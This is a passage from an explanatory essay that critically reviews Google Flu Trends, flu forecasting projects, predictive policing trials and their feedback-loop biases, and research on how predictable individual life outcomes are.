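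That is a fair reason to hide the words, but it doesn't explain the rest of the secrecy. Google adjusted its 2013 model for the amount of news coverage without releasing the coverage data or saying how it had collected them, even though news coverage is not private. Lazer and colleagues found that a file that was supposed to contain the second model's estimates for past years contained the first model's instead. They worked this out from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive, and could find nobody at Google to ask.

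### What last week's figure could do

Google also left out an obvious source of information, the CDC's latest flu figures. Flu spreads over weeks, so a recent official figure is a good guide to the current one. But the model Google ran until 2014 used CDC data only when engineers built or retrained it. Its estimates could therefore stay too high for months during the season, even though the CDC published figures every Friday that showed the error.

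Lazer's team measured how much this reduced accuracy. Their baseline used only the time of year and official figures at least two weeks old. The errors are the average gap between each estimate and the CDC's final figure, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Nowcast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older official figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

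The baseline was much more accurate than Google's estimates. But adding those estimates to the baseline cut its error by a quarter, so the searches contained information that the CDC did not yet have.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's percentage will be the same as last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. It did about as well as a regression on last week's percentage. They argue that simple rules do better when conditions change unpredictably because they have nothing to overfit. In 2009 the rule adapted to swine flu within a week because it used no data from earlier years. A rule that repeated the figure from a year earlier missed the pandemic and had an error of 0.73.

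However, predicting that flu will be the same as last week misses every turning point, just as predicting no change in the world's wars does, so a health official can never learn from it that flu has started to rise.

### The case for the defence

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, thought the critics had been unfair. The CDC revises its flu figures for weeks as late reports arrive from clinics. Most earlier studies had given their baseline models the final figures, which weren't available when the predictions would have been made. Kandula and Shaman instead used an archive of the figures the CDC first released.

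This only narrowed the gap. Excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was still 2.5 times that of the CDC's first releases, though Google's estimates came out about a week earlier. Katsikopoulos and colleagues later repeated their test with first releases, for the weeks where these were available. The errors were 0.27 for last week's figure and 0.42 for Google's estimates.

The stronger part of the defence is that a health department could have corrected Google's estimates. Kandula and Shaman did this with a random forest, which used Google's current estimate together with the estimates and official figures of the previous three weeks. Each correction used only data available by that date. Over four winters the average squared error fell by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. In 2012–13, which they counted separately, it fell by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617, although the paper's summary gives the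 reduction as 80%.

They made these corrections years later, knowing how Google's estimates had failed, so this is a backtest. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, offer some reassurance with a correction simple enough to do by hand. It ignores the level of Google's estimate and uses only its change:

percentage change in official figure = 0.65 × percentage change in Google's estimate

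If last week's official figure was 4% and Google's estimate has risen from 8% to 10%, a rise of 25%, the official figure should rise by about 16%, to 4.65%. This correction uses only the change in Google's estimate, so it works even though the estimate is twice too high. From 2010 to 2013 the squared errors added up to 177.4 for Google's estimates, 17.0 for last week's official figure and 12.1 for the corrected estimates. Somebody could have made the correction in time, because Martin and colleagues got a multiplier of 0.66 for Google's growth rate using only data from before the winter when its estimates failed badly. But the multiplier was 1.1 for the following winter, and it ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 across the regions.

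Kandula and Shaman also tested whether the corrected nowcasts improved forecasts of flu one to four weeks ahead. They used a model related to the autoregression, first with official figures alone and then with the corrected Google estimate added. Adding the estimate cut the average squared error from 0.761 to 0.605, about 20%. Forecasts improved at all four lead times and in all five winters, but got worse in two of the ten regions. Most of the benefit probably came from having one more week of data. Google's uncorrected estimates did not improve the forecasts, even when the researchers left out 2012–13.

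They conclude that people judged Google Flu Trends against goals it was never designed to meet, and Ginsberg and colleagues' paper supports this conclusion. But Google published the estimates for years without the correction that made them useful. Search data also helped least for individual states, where they were most needed because the CDC had no public state figures at the time. Google's state estimates were much less accurate than its regional ones, especially in states with few people.

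Google released a third model in 2013. Its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and Lazer and colleagues found that it was not significantly better than a baseline that used a single official figure from two weeks earlier. For the winter of 2014–15, Google finally built a model that took in CDC data during the season. By Kandula and Shaman's measure, it was not a marked improvement either. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop publishing estimates and give search data to researchers who specialise in infectious disease.

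### How flu forecasting works now

In a project called FluSight, the CDC now collects forecasts from outside teams every week of the flu season and combines them into one. The forecasts and the rules are public. Since the winter of 2021–22, the teams have forecast hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, because covid-19 made the percentage that Google tried to estimate harder to interpret. Covid-19 causes flu-like symptoms, and it changed how readily people see a doctor.

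In mid-November 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 flu forecasts. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives a combined forecast of between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, for a date about two weeks away. The CDC warns that the combined forecast may miss rapid changes. The data are also incomplete, because in 30 states fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported fully for the latest week.

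*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the project's combined forecast was among the best every year, while no single type of model was consistently ahead. In the years when teams forecast doctor visits, statistical models generally did better than machine learning and than models that simulate how the disease spreads. That difference has not been consistent since teams switched to forecasting hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, so practice seems to help.

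More computing power has not made up for having data from so few flu seasons. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team had only two usable seasons of hospital data to learn from, half as many as Google had in 2008. The series started in 2020, and the pandemic had made its first two seasons abnormal. The summary also lists late and incomplete reports, new strains of the virus and changing vaccination rates as difficulties.

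Europe has had a similar project, RespiCast, since 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) found that, over two winters, RespiCast's combined forecasts for one to four weeks ahead beat a forecast of no change in most of the countries it covers. However, the forecast ranges were often too narrow, so the real figure fell outside them too often.

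Forecasts for a whole season are vaguer. In August 2025 the CDC published its expectations for the coming winter's respiratory diseases, and later checked them in its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. The overall peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not follow the course the experts expected.

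## Does predictive policing predict crime?

Police departments check crime forecasts against their own records, but officers record more crime in the places where a forecast sends them, so the departments have no independent test of the forecasts. The CDC's figures were an independent test of Google's flu estimates because the estimates had no effect on how many flu patients the CDC counted.

Some predictive policing systems list small squares on a map where they predict crime, and officers patrol those squares. Others score people by how likely they are to shoot someone or be shot. A system of either type can predict crime well without helping the police reduce it, and even a system that does both can treat people unfairly.

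### Crime as an earthquake

An earthquake makes further earthquakes more likely nearby for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because a burglar who finds an easy target often goes back to it or tries the neighbours. PredPol, a Californian company that became the best-known seller of crime forecasts, built its software on a model of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe how it works. The program divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the current rate of crime in each:

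rate in square n at time t = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's steady rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ. On average, one crime sets off θ others, and ω determines how fast the boost fades.

Suppose a square has a steady rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. A week later this boost has halved, and after a month it is 0.001. A square with a steady rate of 0.035 and no recent crime would rank higher the whole time.

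The program repeats the calculation every night and gives officers a map of the 20 squares with the highest rates. It uses only the type, time and place of each crime.

In an early backtest, the program predicted the time and place of 25% of the burglaries on an average day in part of Los Angeles in 2004 and 2005, according to a New Scientist report quoted in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Field Experiments from other disciplines*. This figure means little without the size of the area flagged because, as Mohler and colleagues point out, anyone can predict a large share of crime by flagging a large area.

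### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler's team tested the model against human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For each shift, the program and an analyst each chose 20 squares. To measure accuracy without patrols scaring criminals away, the team ran "silent" tests, in which officers did not receive the map being scored. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares. For comparison, the team also scored a simple map of the squares with the most crimes in the past seven days.

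| Area | Program | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The program clearly predicted better than the analysts. In Los Angeles the analysts mostly placed their squares on the latest crimes, and only 27% of their squares stayed the same from one day to the next. The program kept 97% of its squares from one day to the next, and 62% were still on the map a month later. So its advantage probably came mostly from μ, the long-run record of each square, and much less from the aftershocks. The obvious baseline would be a map of the squares with the most crimes over the past year, which the formula gives if θ is zero. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier backtests in which models like theirs beat long-run maps, but they did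 not include such a map in the trial.

The trial also tested whether the predictions reduced crime. On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions, a random draw decided whether officers got the program's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues then compared each day's burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles with the minutes officers had spent in the squares. For every 1,000 minutes in the program's squares, there was about one fewer crime. At the usual level of patrol, that was 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. The estimate for the analysts' squares was about half as large and not statistically significant.

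This is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial randomly assigned which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with many crimes. Patrol time would then be lower on days with more crime even if patrols had no effect. The estimated drop was 0.98 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol with the program's map and 0.47 with the analysts' map, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

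The paper's tables allow a simpler comparison that does use the random draw. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the program's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In Southwest, there were 981 and 986, on 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the program's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the program's days. The trial doesn't show that the program helped, but it may have helped a little, since a trial of this size could not reliably detect a difference of a few per cent.

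The paper discloses that Mohler and another author had founded PredPol and that five of the seven authors held stock in it. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a university database that grades policing research, nevertheless rates the trial "very rigorous" and the method "effective".

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran their own trial from June to December 2012, and the research institute RAND evaluated it in 2014. The department's model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month for squares 400 feet (about 120 metres) on a side. Three police districts, chosen at random, received the model's maps, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols.

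RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that received predictions. With only six districts, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The trial also went badly in practice. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and overtime in the three districts with predictions fell from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December.

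In the first four months, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. These two shared a commander, whose officers worked far more hours, questioning people and following up thefts. The third district had the same kind of map but showed no significant change, so the map alone cannot explain the fall. RAND could not determine the cause. The squares marked by the model barely changed from month to month, and RAND's researchers heard officers say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were.

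A later trial in Philadelphia compared ways of patrolling predicted squares. Where a marked car did nothing but patrol them, property crime was 31% lower than expected, but the squares had so few crimes that the result could have been due to chance.

### Right less than 1% of the time

Sankin and Mattu, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Each prediction was that one type of crime was likely in a particular place during a particular shift. Fewer than 100 of them, under 0.5%, matched a crime that was later reported.

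The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that its analysis could count only places that no officer had visited. If an officer visits a predicted location and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred a burglar. Few departments kept or released records of these visits. According to Al-Sibai's *Study Finds That Police “Crime Predicting” AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes*, Plainfield was the only one of 38 departments willing to provide the data.

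The successful Los Angeles test had a rate similar to Plainfield's, so the Plainfield figure doesn't prove that the software was useless. In Los Angeles, the program's maps flagged about 8,700 squares on the days when officers used them, and 81 crimes occurred inside those squares. Fewer than one square in 100 had a crime, even though the program was twice as accurate as the analysts. Burglary is rare in any one block on any one day, so even a good forecast will usually be a false alarm. Judging Plainfield's result would require knowing how often a map of last year's crimes would have been right. Officers may also have visited the most promising squares, which would leave the worst predictions in the sample.

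The low rate is still a practical problem for a police chief, whatever the baseline. In Plainfield, more than 230 predictions went unmatched for every one that came true. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 master's thesis quoted by Sankin and Mattu that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

### Ninety per cent in Chicago

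In 2022 newspapers reported that researchers at the University of Chicago could predict crime a week ahead with 90% accuracy. The researchers, Victor Rotaru and colleagues, had divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet (300 metres) across. Their program searched years of records for patterns in which crimes in one square tend to follow crimes in others, including distant ones, without assuming that crime spreads outwards like earthquake aftershocks. They tested it on later records that had not been used in the search.

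The 90% was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a crime than to one without. It was not the share of predictions that came true. Random guessing scores 50%. A model with an AUC of 90% might catch 80% of the days with a crime and wrongly flag about one in six days without one. If a square has a crime on 50 days out of 1,000, the model catches 40 of them and wrongly flags about 160 other days, so only one alarm in five is right. This is still a strong result for such small areas, but it comes from a backtest, and no police force has used the model in a trial.

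When Rotaru and colleagues raised the crime rate in the model, it predicted more arrests in richer neighbourhoods and fewer in poorer ones. They found similar patterns in seven other American cities and took this as a sign that police under pressure shift their effort towards richer areas. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, who led the work, advised against using the predictions to direct patrols.

### Scoring people

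Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in shootings. The first version of their model scored people by how many homicide victims they were linked to through arrests in the past five years, with more weight on recent links. It counted victims who had been arrested with the person and victims who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. In March 2013, after staff had revised the model's choices, the department put 426 people on what it called the Strategic Subjects List.

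Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed them for a year. There were 405 homicides in Chicago in that time.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Not on the list, but with a co-arrest link to a victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Others with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | Rest of the city | 85 | 0.003% |

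People on the list were more than 200 times as likely to be killed as residents with no record. Yet more than 99% of them survived the year, and more than 99% of the city's homicide victims were not on the list. Even if the police had saved everyone on it, the city would still have had 402 homicides. Saunders and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a percentage can hide this problem. If an old method flags 100,000 people and one of them goes on to kill, and a new method flags 100,000 and six do, that is a 500% improvement, but the police would still have to intervene with all 100,000 to reach the six.

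Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not, and found no significant difference in the chance of being shot or killed. The city's homicides fell after the list appeared, but they had started falling months earlier. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In 69% of the presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

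The list's one measurable effect was on arrests for shootings. Police arrested nine people on the list, against five in the matched group. The numbers are small, but the department explained the difference by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This makes the list a self-affecting forecast, because being on it raises a person's chance of arrest, and the arrest then seems to confirm the score. According to mathematician Cathy O'Neil's mathbabe post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), the police cited the share of arrested people who were on their list as evidence of its accuracy.

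In May 2016 the department told the New York Times that more than 70% of the people shot in the city that year were on the list. But the version of the model in use that summer scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, nearly 400,000 people. In the 2013–14 data, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a plain list of people with arrest records would have done as well. The model's developers reported a better figure, that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But this figure counted offenders as well as victims, so arrests prompted by the list could have raised it.

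The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the department built six versions of its risk model with $3.8 million in federal grants, and that nobody evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police replied that they were already using the fifth. They then left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so someone who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years kept the same score.

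The scores treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if a court later acquitted the person. Someone arrested for a minor, non-violent offence could get a score, while someone with a gunshot wound and no arrest record could not, because the department had no identification number for victims. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's records identified 16% as gang members. People whom the police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

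Unlike a bad flu forecast, a bad score could lead to a person losing his liberty. The inspector general found that the people with scores had the same demographic make-up as people arrested in Chicago. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed out that they were disproportionately people of colour. Whether the scores were fair therefore depended largely on whether the arrests were fair.

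### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime. By chance, police records start with 11 crimes in A and 10 in B. Each month the department sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrols find 10 crimes wherever they go. After one month the records show 21 crimes in A and 10 in B, and after a year they show 131 and 10. Nobody has learned anything about B, because no officer has been there. The forecast that police will find crime in A even looks accurate, because they find it there every month.

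In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and Neville proved that a milder rule doesn't solve the problem. In their model, the chance that a patrol goes to a district is proportional to the district's share of recorded crimes. If districts A and B have equal crime, the split of patrols drifts before settling at an arbitrary level. If A has only slightly more crime than B, A eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

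They also found that the records can be corrected by leaving out some of the crimes that patrols find. A crime found in one district is recorded with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If districts A and B have equal crime but A gets 80% of the patrols and B gets 20%, officers find eight crimes in A for every two in B. On average, the records keep 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 of the crimes in A and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 of those in B, which correctly shows equal crime. The correction fails if one district gets no patrols, so a department has to keep sending some officers to places that the forecast ranks low.

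In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this might look in a real city by running PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. This finding applies to the algorithm with drug records as its input, and PredPol said that it did not use data on drug crimes or arrests. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) nevertheless treats it as a finding about PredPol's product.

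### Would victims' reports break the loop?

PredPol said in its defence that its data came mainly from victims. People report a burglary whether or not a patrol car is in the street, and officers seldom discover burglaries themselves. In the example, suppose victims in each district also report 10 crimes a month.

| What the forecast counts | A after a year | B after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that patrols find | 131 | 10 |
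| Crimes that patrols find and victims' reports | 251 | 130 |
| Victims' reports only | 131 | 130 |

If the department mixes both sources, A's apparent lead shrinks from thirteenfold to about twofold, but A still gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues also conclude that reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. If the department counts only victims' reports, A's lead stays at the one crime it started with. Two extra reports from B would send the patrols there, and even without them the lead disappears once the oldest records fall outside the program's 365-day window. If patrols deter crime, reports from A will also fall, which pushes the patrols towards B. PredPol's defence is therefore largely right about the loop.

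But victims' reports are also biased. American victims report only about a third of property crimes. Suppose A and B each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 60 of them in A but only 40 in B, perhaps because people in B distrust the police or have no insurance. The forecast will always send officers to A. This error arises without any feedback, and collecting more data will not correct it. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated the problem with survey data from Bogotá, where reporting rates differ between districts. In their simulation, a model like PredPol's moved its hot spots away from places where people report less.

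Evidence from real use is limited. In the Los Angeles trial, police made more arrests in the squares the program chose than in those the analysts chose, but not more in proportion to the crime there. The ethnic mix of those arrested was about the same. This suggests the program was no less fair than the analysts, though the analysts may not have been fair. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol's predictions for 38 places and found that the software mostly flagged neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. That could reflect where burglaries happen, who reports them, or both, and the predictions alone can't show which.

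*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore and found that racial bias grew over time in most scenarios. It did not grow in scenarios where the pattern of crime changed enough to move police attention to different neighbourhoods. The three systems also responded differently to the feedback, so we can learn little about one product's fairness by testing another.

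### Bans, and what replaced them

Kent's police stopped using PredPol in 2018. They thought it predicted well but could not show that it had helped reduce crime. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the data were too poor to tell whether the software worked, and the department dropped it in April 2020, citing the cost. Two months later Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its first field test, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. New Orleans and Oakland later banned it too. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired its patents.

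Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban forecasts of where crime will happen. It also allows software that supports a human assessment, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A police force could argue that arrests are such facts, or that an officer reviews every score. Chicago's first list, which staff revised by hand, might well have been legal under the Act.

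Britain is expanding its use of these systems. In February 2025 Amnesty International reported that 32 British police forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had scored individuals. That April the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data on people known to the police and probation services could identify future killers. The ministry said the project was only research. It has the same base-rate problem as Chicago's list, but with a lower base rate, because England and Wales have about 500 to 600 homicides a year among some 60 million people. In August 2025 the government announced a £4 million competition to build a map predicting where crime will happen, for use by 2030. A January 2026 police reform plan added £115 million over three years for AI in policing, though not all of that is for prediction.

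New proposals also call for more data. *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens* (Gilad, 2026) proposes "prevention centers" where AI would combine data from police, hospitals, cities and communities to detect rising risks early. More sources might help a model find people in danger whom the police have never arrested, which Chicago's model could not do. But shootings would still be just as rare, and no trial backs the proposal.

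In the United States, some newer systems pick out people who look suspicious instead of forecasting crimes. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the Border Patrol uses AI to search records from number-plate cameras for unusual driving patterns, and officers then stop the drivers. An officer who stopped one woman on a road trip through several states told her that her route had been flagged. A post in Techdirt's *predictive policing* section describes reporting by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse bank records and pass the results to local police.

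Few drivers are smugglers, so most of these stops are probably mistakes, just as most coup warnings are false alarms. To learn how many are mistakes, the agency would have to record the stops where officers find nothing as carefully as the ones that end in an arrest.

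## How predictable are individual lives when the data are rich?

Chicago's police scored people mainly from arrest records, which leave out most of a person's life. A model that also had data on someone's childhood, health, income and family might predict much better. Researchers have tested this with some of the richest records available, and have tried to estimate how much of the remaining error any model could remove.

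### What a ceiling on prediction means

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) split prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose that among children who look identical in the data, half end up with a grade average of 2.5 and half with 3.5. The best single prediction is 3.0, which has a squared error of 0.25. This is irreducible error, which comes from the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. If a model that learned from too few cases predicts 2.8 instead, its average squared error is 0.29. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which more cases or a better model could remove.

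R² is the share by which a model cuts the squared error of predicting the average for everyone, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. If predicting the average gives a squared error of 0.4, the model's error of 0.29 gives an R² of 1 − 0.29/0.4, or about 0.28. The lowest possible error, 0.25, gives a ceiling of 1 − 0.25/0.4, or about 0.38.

The limit on predictive accuracy depends on the data. A new variable can separate children who previously looked identical, which lowers the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there are far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate.

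It is hard to estimate the limit on how accurate predictions can be. *As good as it gets?*, a paper on the problem, uses the fact that an algorithm must give nearly the same answer for two nearly identical cases. If two nearly identical children have grade averages of 2 and 3, any prediction will miss by at least 0.5 on average. But when the data include thousands of variables, few people are nearly identical, so the method has few pairs to compare.

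### 160 teams and six outcomes

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the study's data for a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine and including data from interviews with parents and teachers, test scores and home visits. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

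The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than a real forecast, because the teams could learn from other children who had already turned 15.

The best of 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did nearly as well and beat many of the teams. It used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same or a similar outcome measured at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them barely helped.

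A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. About 6% of the families had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, a reanalysis of the contest. If a forecaster correctly put a tenth of the families at a 22% risk of eviction and the rest at 4%, the R² would be about 0.05. A charity that helped only the high-risk tenth would reach more than a third of the families facing eviction. But almost four in five families in that tenth would keep their homes even without help, so a landlord who refused to rent to that group would mostly turn away good tenants.

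Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

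Some things were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). For height, a model using only the child's sex and height at age nine, relative to other children that age, did as well as the best complex model. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used half the families and did not test the newest methods.

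### Why the predictions missed

Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who led the Fragile Families study, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's public policy school, that either luck matters greatly in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. To investigate, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They mostly chose families whose child had grades far above or below what the contest's best model predicted.

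Bella had a stable early childhood. After the last survey used for the predictions, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, who got 1.75. During the term when his grades were measured, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

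Better questions might have helped in other cases. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning when her mother's life was chaotic. The survey had not asked about such neighbours. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. She had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but this did not show that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police.

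With hindsight, it is easy to find an event in almost any life that could explain a bad school term. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this bias by not telling the lead interviewers the children's predicted or actual grades. Most importantly, they could not identify a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each explanation seemed to fit only one child or a few, so a survey would need an enormous number of questions to cover them all.

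### Whole populations and language models

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic, writing in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that accurate predictions about individuals "are indeed possible" with highly detailed data. They used official records of the jobs, incomes and hospital diagnoses of Denmark's six million people. Their model, life2vec, treats each record as a sentence in an artificial language and each life as a text. It learned the language by filling in missing words, as some language models do, and then predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would survive the four years from January 2016.

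The Technical University of Denmark's 2023 announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives*, said that the model predicted the time of death "with high accuracy". But the model estimated only whether someone would survive a four-year period. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that it was more than 78% accurate. Because over 95% of the group survived, a program that always answered "survives" would have been right more often. The researchers had calculated the exact figure, 78.8%, as if half the people had died, so that guessing would score 50%.

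If 2% of 100,000 people die within four years, and the model correctly classifies 78.8% of both those who die and those who survive, it flags 1,576 of the 2,000 who die and 20,776 of the 98,000 who survive. Only 7% of the people it flags die. The Political Instability Task Force's model of civil wars had about the same share of correct warnings.

Life2vec scored 0.41 on Savcisens and colleagues' main measure, a corrected correlation between prediction and outcome where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11% better than the rival methods, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the uncertainty. The 2023 preprint lists five people who died after the model rated them low risk. Two died in accidents, one of brain cancer, one of cervical cancer and one of a heart attack.

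*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tougher test, a contest in which teams tried different methods on the same data. The 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–23. Some teams trained their models on survey data from 987 people, and others on official register data from about four million. The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts that someone will.

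| F1 score | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, education and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | not recorded |
| A life2vec-type model, or a language model | not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its scores. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best survey model and the best register model on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. Asking people whether they wanted a child improved predictions more than adding millions of records did. The best register model improved little after its first 100,000 cases, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main source of its error.

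Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling on how well births can be predicted by simulating a population in which people know whether they want a child and never change their minds. Chance affects only how long conception takes, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. Real couples also separate, lose jobs and reconsider, so the true ceiling is probably lower. Health or genetic data might make some of the biological chance predictable, which would raise it. The best model identified only 66% of the people in the survey who went on to have a child.

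Other tests of language models are more encouraging. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapted a language model to survey histories of about 65,000 people and outperformed traditional models across 18 kinds of task. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) turned official records into text and found that language models could use it effectively to predict who would move home. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by British children born in 1958. These results suggest that language models can find useful information in material that older methods handle badly. But a child's writing directly reflects her abilities, and is much weaker evidence of whether her family will be evicted six years later. Outperforming an older model also doesn't show how close the new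 one is to the limit of what can be predicted.

### One market, eight histories

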